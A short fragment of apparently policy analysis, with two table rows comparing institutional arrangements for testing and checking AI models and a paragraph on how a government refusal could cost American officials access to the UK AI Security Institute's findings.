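| Division by subject | Moderate | Low | Risks that fit no category | Works, with less information | Security tests abroad stop; the AI Office can still check documents |
| International body | Moderate | Possible between rival bodies | Developers and states that stay out | Can meet, but with less evidence | Can meet, but has nothing to verify independently |

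Refusal could also hurt the American side. If the British government responded by keeping AISI's findings to itself, American officials would lose a second opinion on their own companies' models.
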